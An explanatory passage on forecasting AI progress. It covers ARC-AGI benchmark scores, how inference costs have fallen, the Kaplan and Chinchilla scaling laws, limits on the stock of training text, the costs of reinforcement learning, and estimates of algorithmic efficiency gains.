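Hidden test puzzles stop a model from memorising answers, but a developer can still train it on many similar puzzles, which brings back the stored skill that Chollet wanted to exclude. Some scores fit this worry. ARC Prize lists a small model called Inkling 2 Small at 81.7 per cent on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on the games of ARC-AGI-3, so it could not use much of what it learned for the puzzles in the games.

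GPT-5.6 showed the same gap in July, scoring 92.5 per cent on one test and 7.78 on the other, but mostly for a different reason. It was losing what it had already worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to settings that preserve reasoning and condense the history. Zeng and colleagues went further without retraining the model. Their harness has it write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 scored 95 per cent on the public games. Those games are easier than the hidden ones and anyone can study them, so the figure is not comparable with 7.78, but it does show that the model could work out rules.

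The 100 per cent human score on ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two of the two to ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It isn't a typical person's score. On ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, crowd workers averaged 64 per cent, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. The o3 preview scored 82.8 per cent on that set with only six attempts per puzzle, so it had already passed the average worker in 2024.

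The tests are still useful, but a score on its own supports only the claim that a particular model, in a particular harness and at a particular price, can do puzzles of this kind. ARC Prize does not regard even a full score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It plans a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

### Why the same score gets cheaper

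ARC is a single family of puzzles, and its costs come from a handful of runs. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the trend more broadly in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price then available, and estimated how the cost of a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They focused on models that were the cheapest at their level when released. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics. They summarise the trend as a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

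To separate the causes, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to. Competition keeps profits on these models low, so their prices should follow the cost of running them. Those prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on both tests. They divided this by the improvement in hardware to estimate the part due to algorithms, and attributed the difference between the open-weight trend and the overall trend to shrinking profit margins.

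| Yearly factor | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Shrinking margins | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The algorithmic factor is nearly the same in both columns, and almost all the difference comes from the margins. The estimates are rough. For science questions, the 90 per cent interval for the algorithmic factor runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The hardware factor may also be slightly too high. Gundlach and colleagues assume that costs fall by 30 per cent a year, which gives 1.43, but the source they cite reports that performance per dollar rises by 30 per cent a year, which gives 1.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the lower figure, which would make the algorithmic factor for science questions about 3.5.

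"Algorithms" here covers everything except hardware and margins, including better training data and training small models to imitate large ones. The ARC contest provides examples of such savings, because entrants have a fixed amount of hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a model with 176 billion parameters on four modest L4 chips, which together hold 96 gigabytes. The full model would need 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, but only 66 at three bits. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised parts, stored most of the rest at three bits per parameter, and then retrained the model to recover the lost accuracy.

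The system scored 87.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in twelve hours. If that run covered the contest's 240 hidden puzzles, each puzzle used 12 minutes of one chip's time. At a rental price of up to a dollar an hour, that would cost at most about 20 cents. The 2025 winner spent 20 cents a puzzle and scored 24 per cent. Faisal reports that another entrant won the 2026 contest with 91.25 per cent.

Prices fall fastest for new abilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices on science questions fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7 for the lowest. The ARC record fits this pattern, as does a more recent case. Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that in November 2026 the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15 per cent of the cost per task, less than three months after Astra came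 out.

### Why the best score gets dearer

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how both trends can hold. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next small improvement needs 100 times as much inference, the record costs 10 times as much. On science questions, about half the apparent progress among the most cost-efficient models went along with higher spending. The share was much smaller for mathematics and programming.

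The philosopher Toby Ord raised the same issue for agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves. The research organisation METR measures agents by the length of task they complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. That length has grown exponentially, and Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines how the cost has changed. He divides an agent's cost by the time a person would need, so an agent that spends $30 on a two-hour job costs $15 an hour. If task length and cost both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same and agents remain as competitive as they were. If cost grows faster than task length, the longest tasks on METR's graph may be ones that nobody would pay an agent to do. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially.

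This is disputed. A later analysis of agents' costs found that successive frontier models had not become more expensive relative to people on the longest tasks each could manage. Capping the spending on each task at a thirty-second of the human cost barely slowed the growth in the length of tasks they could manage. This need not conflict with the rising costs that Gundlach and colleagues found. Their tests have a fixed set of questions, so spending more always raises the cost relative to a person's, whereas METR's tasks get longer and would cost more with people too.

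Forecasters need to estimate separately when a machine will first do a task and when it will do it cheaply. If a new system costs 50 times what a person charges for a job, and prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it will match the person's price in about 1.7 to 2.4 years. A forecaster who took o3's $4,560 price in December 2024 as a lasting barrier would have been proved wrong in much less time than that.

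## How much compute it takes to improve a language model

The price of solving ARC puzzles fell partly because models got better, and one way to improve a model is to train it with more compute. A scaling law is a fitted formula for calculating a model's loss from its size, data and compute. Developers can use it to estimate the benefit of a training run before paying for it, and forecasters can use it to estimate how steeply the compute needed for further improvement rises.

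### Kaplan's law and Chinchilla's correction

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell along a smooth curve over more than six orders of magnitude. With each amount of compute C spent in the best way, the curve was

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times the compute lowered the loss by 11 per cent. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference. The formula has no floor, although Kaplan and his co-authors pointed out that the curve had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

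"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found that the advice was wrong and that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Training normally takes smaller steps towards the end of a run, but Kaplan's team had judged models partway through a schedule meant for a longer run, which made short runs look worse than they were. Most of the team's models were also very small. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with a quarter of Gopher's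 parameters and over four times its tokens, using about the same compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

Their formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an ideal model of the text.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
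- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens, with B and β in the same roles.

The last two terms together are the reducible loss. In these symbols, the rule of thumb for training compute is C ≈ 6ND. Running the model takes about two of the six FLOP, and calculating the corrections takes the other four.

The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the published values fitted the data badly. Those values implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error. The new fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β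 = 0.366, and it agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla used.

With these values, the formula shows why Chinchilla won:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Gopher would have needed about 2.3 times its compute to match Chinchilla while keeping its own ratio of tokens to parameters. So part of the compute requirement that Kaplan's law described came from dividing compute poorly between parameters and tokens.

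### Halving the reducible loss

For a fixed budget, a larger model leaves fewer tokens, because D = C/(6N). The best division is the one where moving a little compute from size to data no longer helps, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Putting these back into the formula makes both terms of the reducible loss fall at the same rate:

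L − E ∝ C^(−κ), where κ = αβ/(α+β)

With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, κ is 0.0952/0.62, or 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the compute. With the refitted exponents, κ is 0.178, and halving the loss takes about 50 times the compute. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a separate fit to different web text, with both exponents at 0.353, which also gives about 50 times the compute.

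If both exponents in this formula were one half, κ would be a quarter and compute would rise with the fourth power of performance. Thompson and colleagues had already derived that rate as the theoretical minimum for image recognition. For real language models, compute rises faster, with roughly the sixth power of performance.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If better methods also cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 3 each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

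| Law | What halves | Compute needed | Years at 5-fold growth | Years with the efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | total loss | 1,000,000 times | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| Chinchilla, as published | reducible loss | 90 times | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla, refitted | reducible loss | 50 times | 2.4 | 1.4 |

The last column depends on growth that may not continue. The factor of 50 is also uncertain, since moving both exponents by one standard error changes it to about 40 or 60. A bigger concern is that today's biggest runs use about 300,000 times as much compute as the largest fixed budget in Hoffmann's experiments, which was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula fits its own data well but predicts worse the further one extrapolates to larger budgets.

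### A floor on prediction error

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of text, the unpredictability that remains even for an ideal predictor. If a story reports the toss of a fair coin, a reader who has not reached the result can do no better than give each side a probability of one half. This is a limit in principle for every predictor, human or machine, that sees only the preceding text.

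The floor on prediction error limits how accurately a model can predict what comes next in a text, not how capable it can become. A model at the floor still couldn't reliably predict coin tosses, but it would predict proofs, chess games and laboratory results as well as the preceding text allows. That could take more skill than writing them, because the author of a table of measurements can copy the numbers from an instrument, while the model has to infer them. The floor also doesn't determine how well a model can do once developers train it to reach correct answers instead of imitating text.

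The value of E is also poorly known. It comes from extending a curve to infinite size and data, and the three fits give 1.69, 1.82 and 1.87. Part of that spread reflects different text, and the units depend on how a developer divides text into tokens. A loss of 1.82 equals the uncertainty of choosing among about six equally likely tokens. By the same fit, Chinchilla's loss equals that of choosing among about seven, which makes the model seem close to the limit.

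But a small drop in average loss can accompany a large gain in ability. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult inference, and a model improves from giving the right token a 10 per cent chance to giving it 90 per cent. The loss on that token falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.0022, or about 1.4 per cent of Chinchilla's reducible loss. Among actual models, the refitted formula puts the total losses of Chinchilla and Gopher only 0.03 apart, yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

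### Smooth loss and sudden scores

A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in a test score because of the same compounding that kept early ARC-AGI-2 scores near zero. If the average loss on the tokens of a correct answer is ℓ, the model writes the whole k-token answer with probability e^(−kℓ). In the table, ℓ is assumed to halve with every 50-fold increase in compute, with no lower limit above zero.

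| Compute | Loss per answer token | One-token answer correct | 20-token answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 50 times | 0.2 | 82% | 2% |
| 2,500 times | 0.1 | 90% | 14% |
| 125,000 times | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 6 million times | 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

The last column shows almost no progress in the first two rows and then a rapid rise. Giving credit for each correct token would make the same progress look gradual.

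Some jumps may be real, as when a model stops memorising sums and learns a method for adding. Thousands of such changes at different times can still average out to a smooth curve. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes from past results that it is hard to predict when a new ability will first appear, but that once a model shows some sign of it, more compute usually improves it predictably. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate with some confidence from a score that has begun to rise, but not from one that is still no better than random guessing.

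### Steep but predictable

Toby Ord gives the pessimistic reading of the scaling laws in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. Under Kaplan's law, compute then rises with the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy takes a million times the compute. Computer scientists seldom consider a method practical when the compute it needs grows that fast. Ord adds that efficiency gains only divide the compute needed by a constant and don't change the power. He concludes that the laws prove "poor but predictable scaling".

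The million-fold figure is correct for Kaplan's formula, but it is a questionable measure of progress. If the formula includes a floor, E, no amount of compute can halve a total loss of 2.0, because the result would be below E. Ord notes that Chinchilla's curve bends away from a straight power law and takes this as a sign of even worse scaling, but a floor would produce such a bend even if the reducible loss kept falling at a steady rate. Halving the reducible loss takes 50 to 90 times as much compute, which is still a lot. However, as the MMLU result shows, a given drop in either total or reducible loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in usefulness.

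One GPT generation may be a more natural unit. By Ord's own figures, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 used about 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so each generation used roughly 70 times more compute than the last. If that compute is divided well between model size and training data, such an increase roughly halves the reducible loss. Users noticed a large difference between generations, and companies paid for the next one.

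The case for the optimistic reading is that a company can accept a high price if it knows the price in advance and expects the product to be worth more. Ord accepts much of this. He thinks early supporters of scaling were enthusiastic because they saw room to increase spending, and he grants that financial returns may grow much faster than accuracy.

The two sides often mean different things by "diminishing returns". A power law always has diminishing returns in the ordinary sense, but *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* would reserve the phrase for results worse than the known law predicts. Epoch AI found little public evidence of such results in 2025. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by about 20 points on graduate-level science questions, compared with a recent trend of 14 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI agreed that scaling was getting harder in a looser sense, because each step needed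 more money, chips, power and data.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, connects the two readings. The C in a scaling law, Lu argues, is an abstract amount of work, and the law leaves open how much time and energy the work takes. If a developer has the same physical resources every year and efficiency doubles r times a year, then after t years the total work done has grown by a factor of

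1 + (2^(rt) − 1)/(r ln 2)

With no efficiency gains, the 50-fold increase needed to halve the reducible loss takes about 50 years. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, the rate that Hernandez and Brown measured for image recognition, the increase takes a little over six years. If efficiency triples every year, it takes less than four.

Lu calls repeated doublings of efficiency "not optional", which is right over a decade or more but too strong for the recent past, when developers could also spend more. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, while the performance each dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Together, these increase training compute about fivefold a year, with most of the growth coming from higher spending. But if costs kept rising at that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $28 trillion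 in ten years, so forecasters who extend the compute trend that far have to explain where the efficiency will come from.

### The stock of human text

Spending more money does not quickly increase the supply of human writing. Under Chinchilla's rule, training data should grow with roughly the square root of compute, so fivefold growth in compute a year calls for 2.2 times as much text each year.

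*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate starts from roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index, with about 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, this gives about 510 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues then kept the 10 to 40 per cent they judged good enough for training, and increased that amount because a model can usefully train on the same text several times.

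They expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate. A rough check gives a similar date. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, about the largest today, would need 58 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. If demand grew 2.2-fold a year, it would pass 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2028.

Most developers train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to run afterwards. Meta trained Llama 3-70B on about ten times as many tokens as the rule recommends. At ten times the recommended ratio, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 180 trillion tokens. The latest estimate, from an Epoch AI report in September 2025, is that developers could plausibly run out of general-purpose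 public text before 2027.

Some languages have much less text. Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If Chinese made up the same share of the usable stock of text, that would be about 4 trillion tokens.

Forecasts of this limit have changed before because methods for using text improved, even though the amount of text in the world hardly changed. In 2022 Villalobos's group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, assuming a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. Training on the same text several times raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

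After running out of new text, developers could still improve models for a while by enlarging them and holding the text at 300 trillion tokens. In the Chinchilla formula, however, even an infinitely large model would halve the reducible loss only about once more. Villalobos and colleagues similarly find that this strategy gives at most the equivalent of about a 100-fold increase in compute.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but that the gains fade quickly after that. With many more passes, a model starts to memorise its examples and gets worse on new text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies ways to prevent this by altering the text during training so that no example is repeated exactly.

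Models can also write training text. A model trained carelessly on its own output loses rare cases first, because it produces them less often than people do, and the loss worsens with each round, a problem called model collapse. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) uses a safer method, in which a model rewrites human documents so that the new text stays close to a human source. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data reliable only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. A year later Epoch AI expected synthetic data, along with images and video, to give developers enough training data until 2030 even if human text ran out.

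Mathematics and programming came first because a computer can check the answers. A model can write a thousand solutions to a problem, and a program can discard the wrong ones, so the remaining data may be better than the model's typical output.

### What reinforcement learning costs

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses such checks directly. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. RL needs problems and a way to check answers, but no human-written solutions.

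Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out how performance grows with RL compute. Because a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s is 1, a compute of ten times C_mid gives 91 per cent of the possible gain, and a hundred times gives 99 per cent.

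They fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the second half. Most of the common refinements to the method changed how fast the model approached its ceiling but not the ceiling itself. A few changes raised the ceiling. A small numerical fix, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, raised it from 52 to 61 per cent, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. So a plateau in RL is a limit of the particular training method and model.

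Nobody can reliably locate a ceiling from a run that is still far below it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore uses a straight line for the middle of the curve, where every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount to the score. In its experiments, a model's loss before RL predicted how well RL would work. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that both formulas fit well but extrapolate reliably only to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less well in programming and planning.

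Improving frontier models appears to take a lot of compute. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares OpenAI's published charts for its first reasoning models. Giving a model 100 times as much inference compute typically raised its score on a mathematics contest from 20 to 80 per cent, whereas achieving the same improvement through reinforcement learning (RL) took about 10,000 times as much RL compute. One reason is that the model learns little from each attempt. In ordinary training every token provides a correction, but a pass or fail at the end of a 10,000-token solution carries at most one bit of information.

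At first, developers could nevertheless scale up RL without adding much to total compute, because they had started with so little of it. If RL uses 1 per cent as much compute as the earlier training, a tenfold increase in RL raises total compute by only 9 per cent. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold. In October 2025 Ord thought leading companies were close to that point. He estimated that an improvement as large as a GPT generation would need a million times more RL compute, and he expected the RL gains that need little extra compute to end after roughly one more tenfold increase.

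His arithmetic about the small starting base is sound, but the exchange rate of 10,000 to 100 comes from a few charts, some of which have no numbers on the compute axis. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that the data are limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

Progress has not slowed in the year since. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which had risen by 6 points a year for models without reasoning, was still rising by 14 a year in November 2026. Developers improved their methods and base models over the same period, so this doesn't refute Ord's estimate of how RL scales. But he also suggested that the industry may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. That forecast was based on fixed training methods, as were the 2020 projections for ImageNet.

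## How much of AI's efficiency gain comes from better algorithms

Many forecasts of training compute assume that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. The figure comes largely from one study of published models. Some researchers have since argued that it is too high, others that it is too low, and others that it measures something other than the invention of better algorithms.

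### One method measured against another

A new method's compute-equivalent gain measures how much compute it saves. Suppose training a model the old way takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP, and a new method reaches the same loss with 2 × 10^18. The gain is 3, because the old method needs three times as much compute. In general, if the old method with compute C does as well as the new one with compute C/f(C), the gain is f(C).

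The gain can depend on the budget. In this invented example, it doubles whenever the old method's compute rises a hundredfold:

| Old method | New method, same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 5 × 10^17 FLOP | 2 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP | 4 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1.25 × 10^21 FLOP | 8 |

At 10^18 FLOP, the new method is twice as efficient as the old one. If compute budgets then grow a hundredfold, it becomes four times as efficient, even without any new algorithmic advance. This dependence on scale explains much of the disagreement about algorithmic progress.

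### Threefold a year, inferred from 231 models

Ho and colleagues did not train models with old and new methods. They collected published results on how well language models predict Wikipedia articles and an older set of texts called the Penn Treebank. For 231 models from 2012 to 2023 they had everything they needed, and they fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula:

L = A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

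The equation omits the floor E, and t is the number of years since a reference date. Each year of progress makes one parameter as useful as e^a parameters were a year earlier, and one token as useful as e^b tokens were. If a model from 2022 predicts text better than a model from 2018 with the same N and D, the fit attributes the difference to a and b. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(a+b) a year.

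Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. They call this extrapolation naive, and their data don't directly show even a 10,000-fold gain. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, and they attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data.

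The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction. Suppose two companies release equally good models in the same year, one with excellent methods and little data, the other with poor methods and a huge amount of data. Data then looks almost useless, so the fitted β is too small. The yearly rate of progress in using data is the yearly improvement divided by β, so the estimate is too high. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the estimate is too low. In a simulation where the true rate was 45 per cent a year, the estimate was 93 per cent when the correlation between methods and data was −0.5, and 16.5 per cent when it was +0.5.

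Controlled experiments put the exponent β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. On a first pass, Whitfill concludes that their rate may be nine times too high, which would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years. This is probably too pessimistic. A formula without a floor gives smaller exponents, but it also shrinks the estimated yearly improvement by about the same proportion, so their ratio hardly changes. Ho and colleagues report that including a floor made no practical difference to their halving times. Whitfill's general warning still applies, because no statistical fit can fully separate the effect of methods from that of compute when the same companies choose both.

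### Putting the old parts back

Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) swapped the components of a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters for alternatives, one at a time. After each swap, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

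| Newer component | Older or simpler alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each step (RMSNorm) | rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights | plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a response function for the units | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | older schedules | under 1.05 |

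The gains were smaller still in combination. Multiplying the separate figures for four of the changes gives a gain of 3.55 times, but a transformer with all four older components needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. Compared with an LSTM, the design that dominated language modelling before transformers, the modern transformer had a measured gain of 7.9 times, well below the 21.7 times predicted by multiplication.

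They explain the difference with a car. A Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part contributed when engineers first introduced it.

Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. They put the gain from better data at threefold at most, and the gain from better ways of dividing text into tokens at about 1.6-fold. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, added a gain of about twofold. With these included, the total gain at small scale was about 76-fold, far short of the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain.

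### Gains that grow with scale

Most of the missing factor appeared when they varied the amount of compute. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and has to carry whatever it will need later in a memory of fixed size. A transformer can look back at any earlier token in its input. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the reducible loss of each:

- transformer: L − E ∝ C^(−0.093)
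- LSTM: L − E ∝ C^(−0.067)

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, even though their exponents look similar. At a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. By these exponents, the gain grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a 77-fold gain.

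Chinchilla's correction to Kaplan's rule also became more valuable with scale, because the two rules give similar results near the compute budgets that Kaplan's team tested and diverge at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published Chinchilla formula, assuming that developers had followed Kaplan's rule exactly. Real developers didn't make their models as large as that rule implies. For Gopher's compute, the rule as Gundlach and colleagues write it gives about 720 billion parameters, but Gopher had 280 billion.

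They then extrapolated everything to a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, mainly mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. Two changes account for 88 per cent of the total, and both matter mainly because budgets grew. The figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total. Better data, which the table leaves out, and many small, untested improvements could each explain part of the difference.

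The largest transformer behind these figures had only 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. At 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures require extrapolating the curves to about 65,000 times more compute. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the total. With the curves held in place at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent narrower and 35,860 if it were 25 per cent wider.

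The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless accepts the study as conclusive evidence that past progress favoured large scales. The experiments are good evidence for the direction of the effect but much weaker for its size.

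Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models also grew with compute. It reached a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP in one study and a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP in the other. The estimates differ, but both are well above the constant factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

If gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changed nothing else, its efficiency gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year, while its gain over an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of 2. The 63 per cent growth comes from larger training budgets rather than new inventions, so it would stop if budgets stopped growing.

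### Catching up with an existing model

Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly new models match earlier ones with less training compute. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was 57-fold a year.

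Two models from the same developer show a similar pace. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. That corresponds to a reduction in training compute of about 40-fold a year.

The results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, so no single figure deserves much confidence. The highest came from a level that Grok 3 reached first, using a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, a drop too large to be explained by a week of improvement in methods.

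A critic argued that Grok 3 and another inefficient model, Llama 3.1-405B, were responsible for the high averages. Scher removed both and still got 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections are harder to answer:

- Developers of newer models may have trained them for these particular tests.
- Reasoning models do better partly because they use more inference compute, which the comparison ignores.
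- Choosing the model with the lowest estimated compute favours models whose compute somebody has underestimated.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used nearly the same method to check its main results, and also found a very wide range. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, and offered to bet on it. The critic declined the bet but gave a forecast on the same index that works out at about 13-fold, so they disagreed more about the method than about what would happen.

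Matching an existing model is easier than being the first to reach its level of ability. Once a strong model exists, a developer can train a smaller one to imitate it, which is called distillation. An essay from Epoch AI describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and took 3 per cent of its training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which distillation requires. A developer building the best model in the world has no stronger model to imitate. The 44-fold saving on ImageNet also came from matching an existing model, AlexNet, though it did not depend on imitating it.

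### Better data under the name of algorithms

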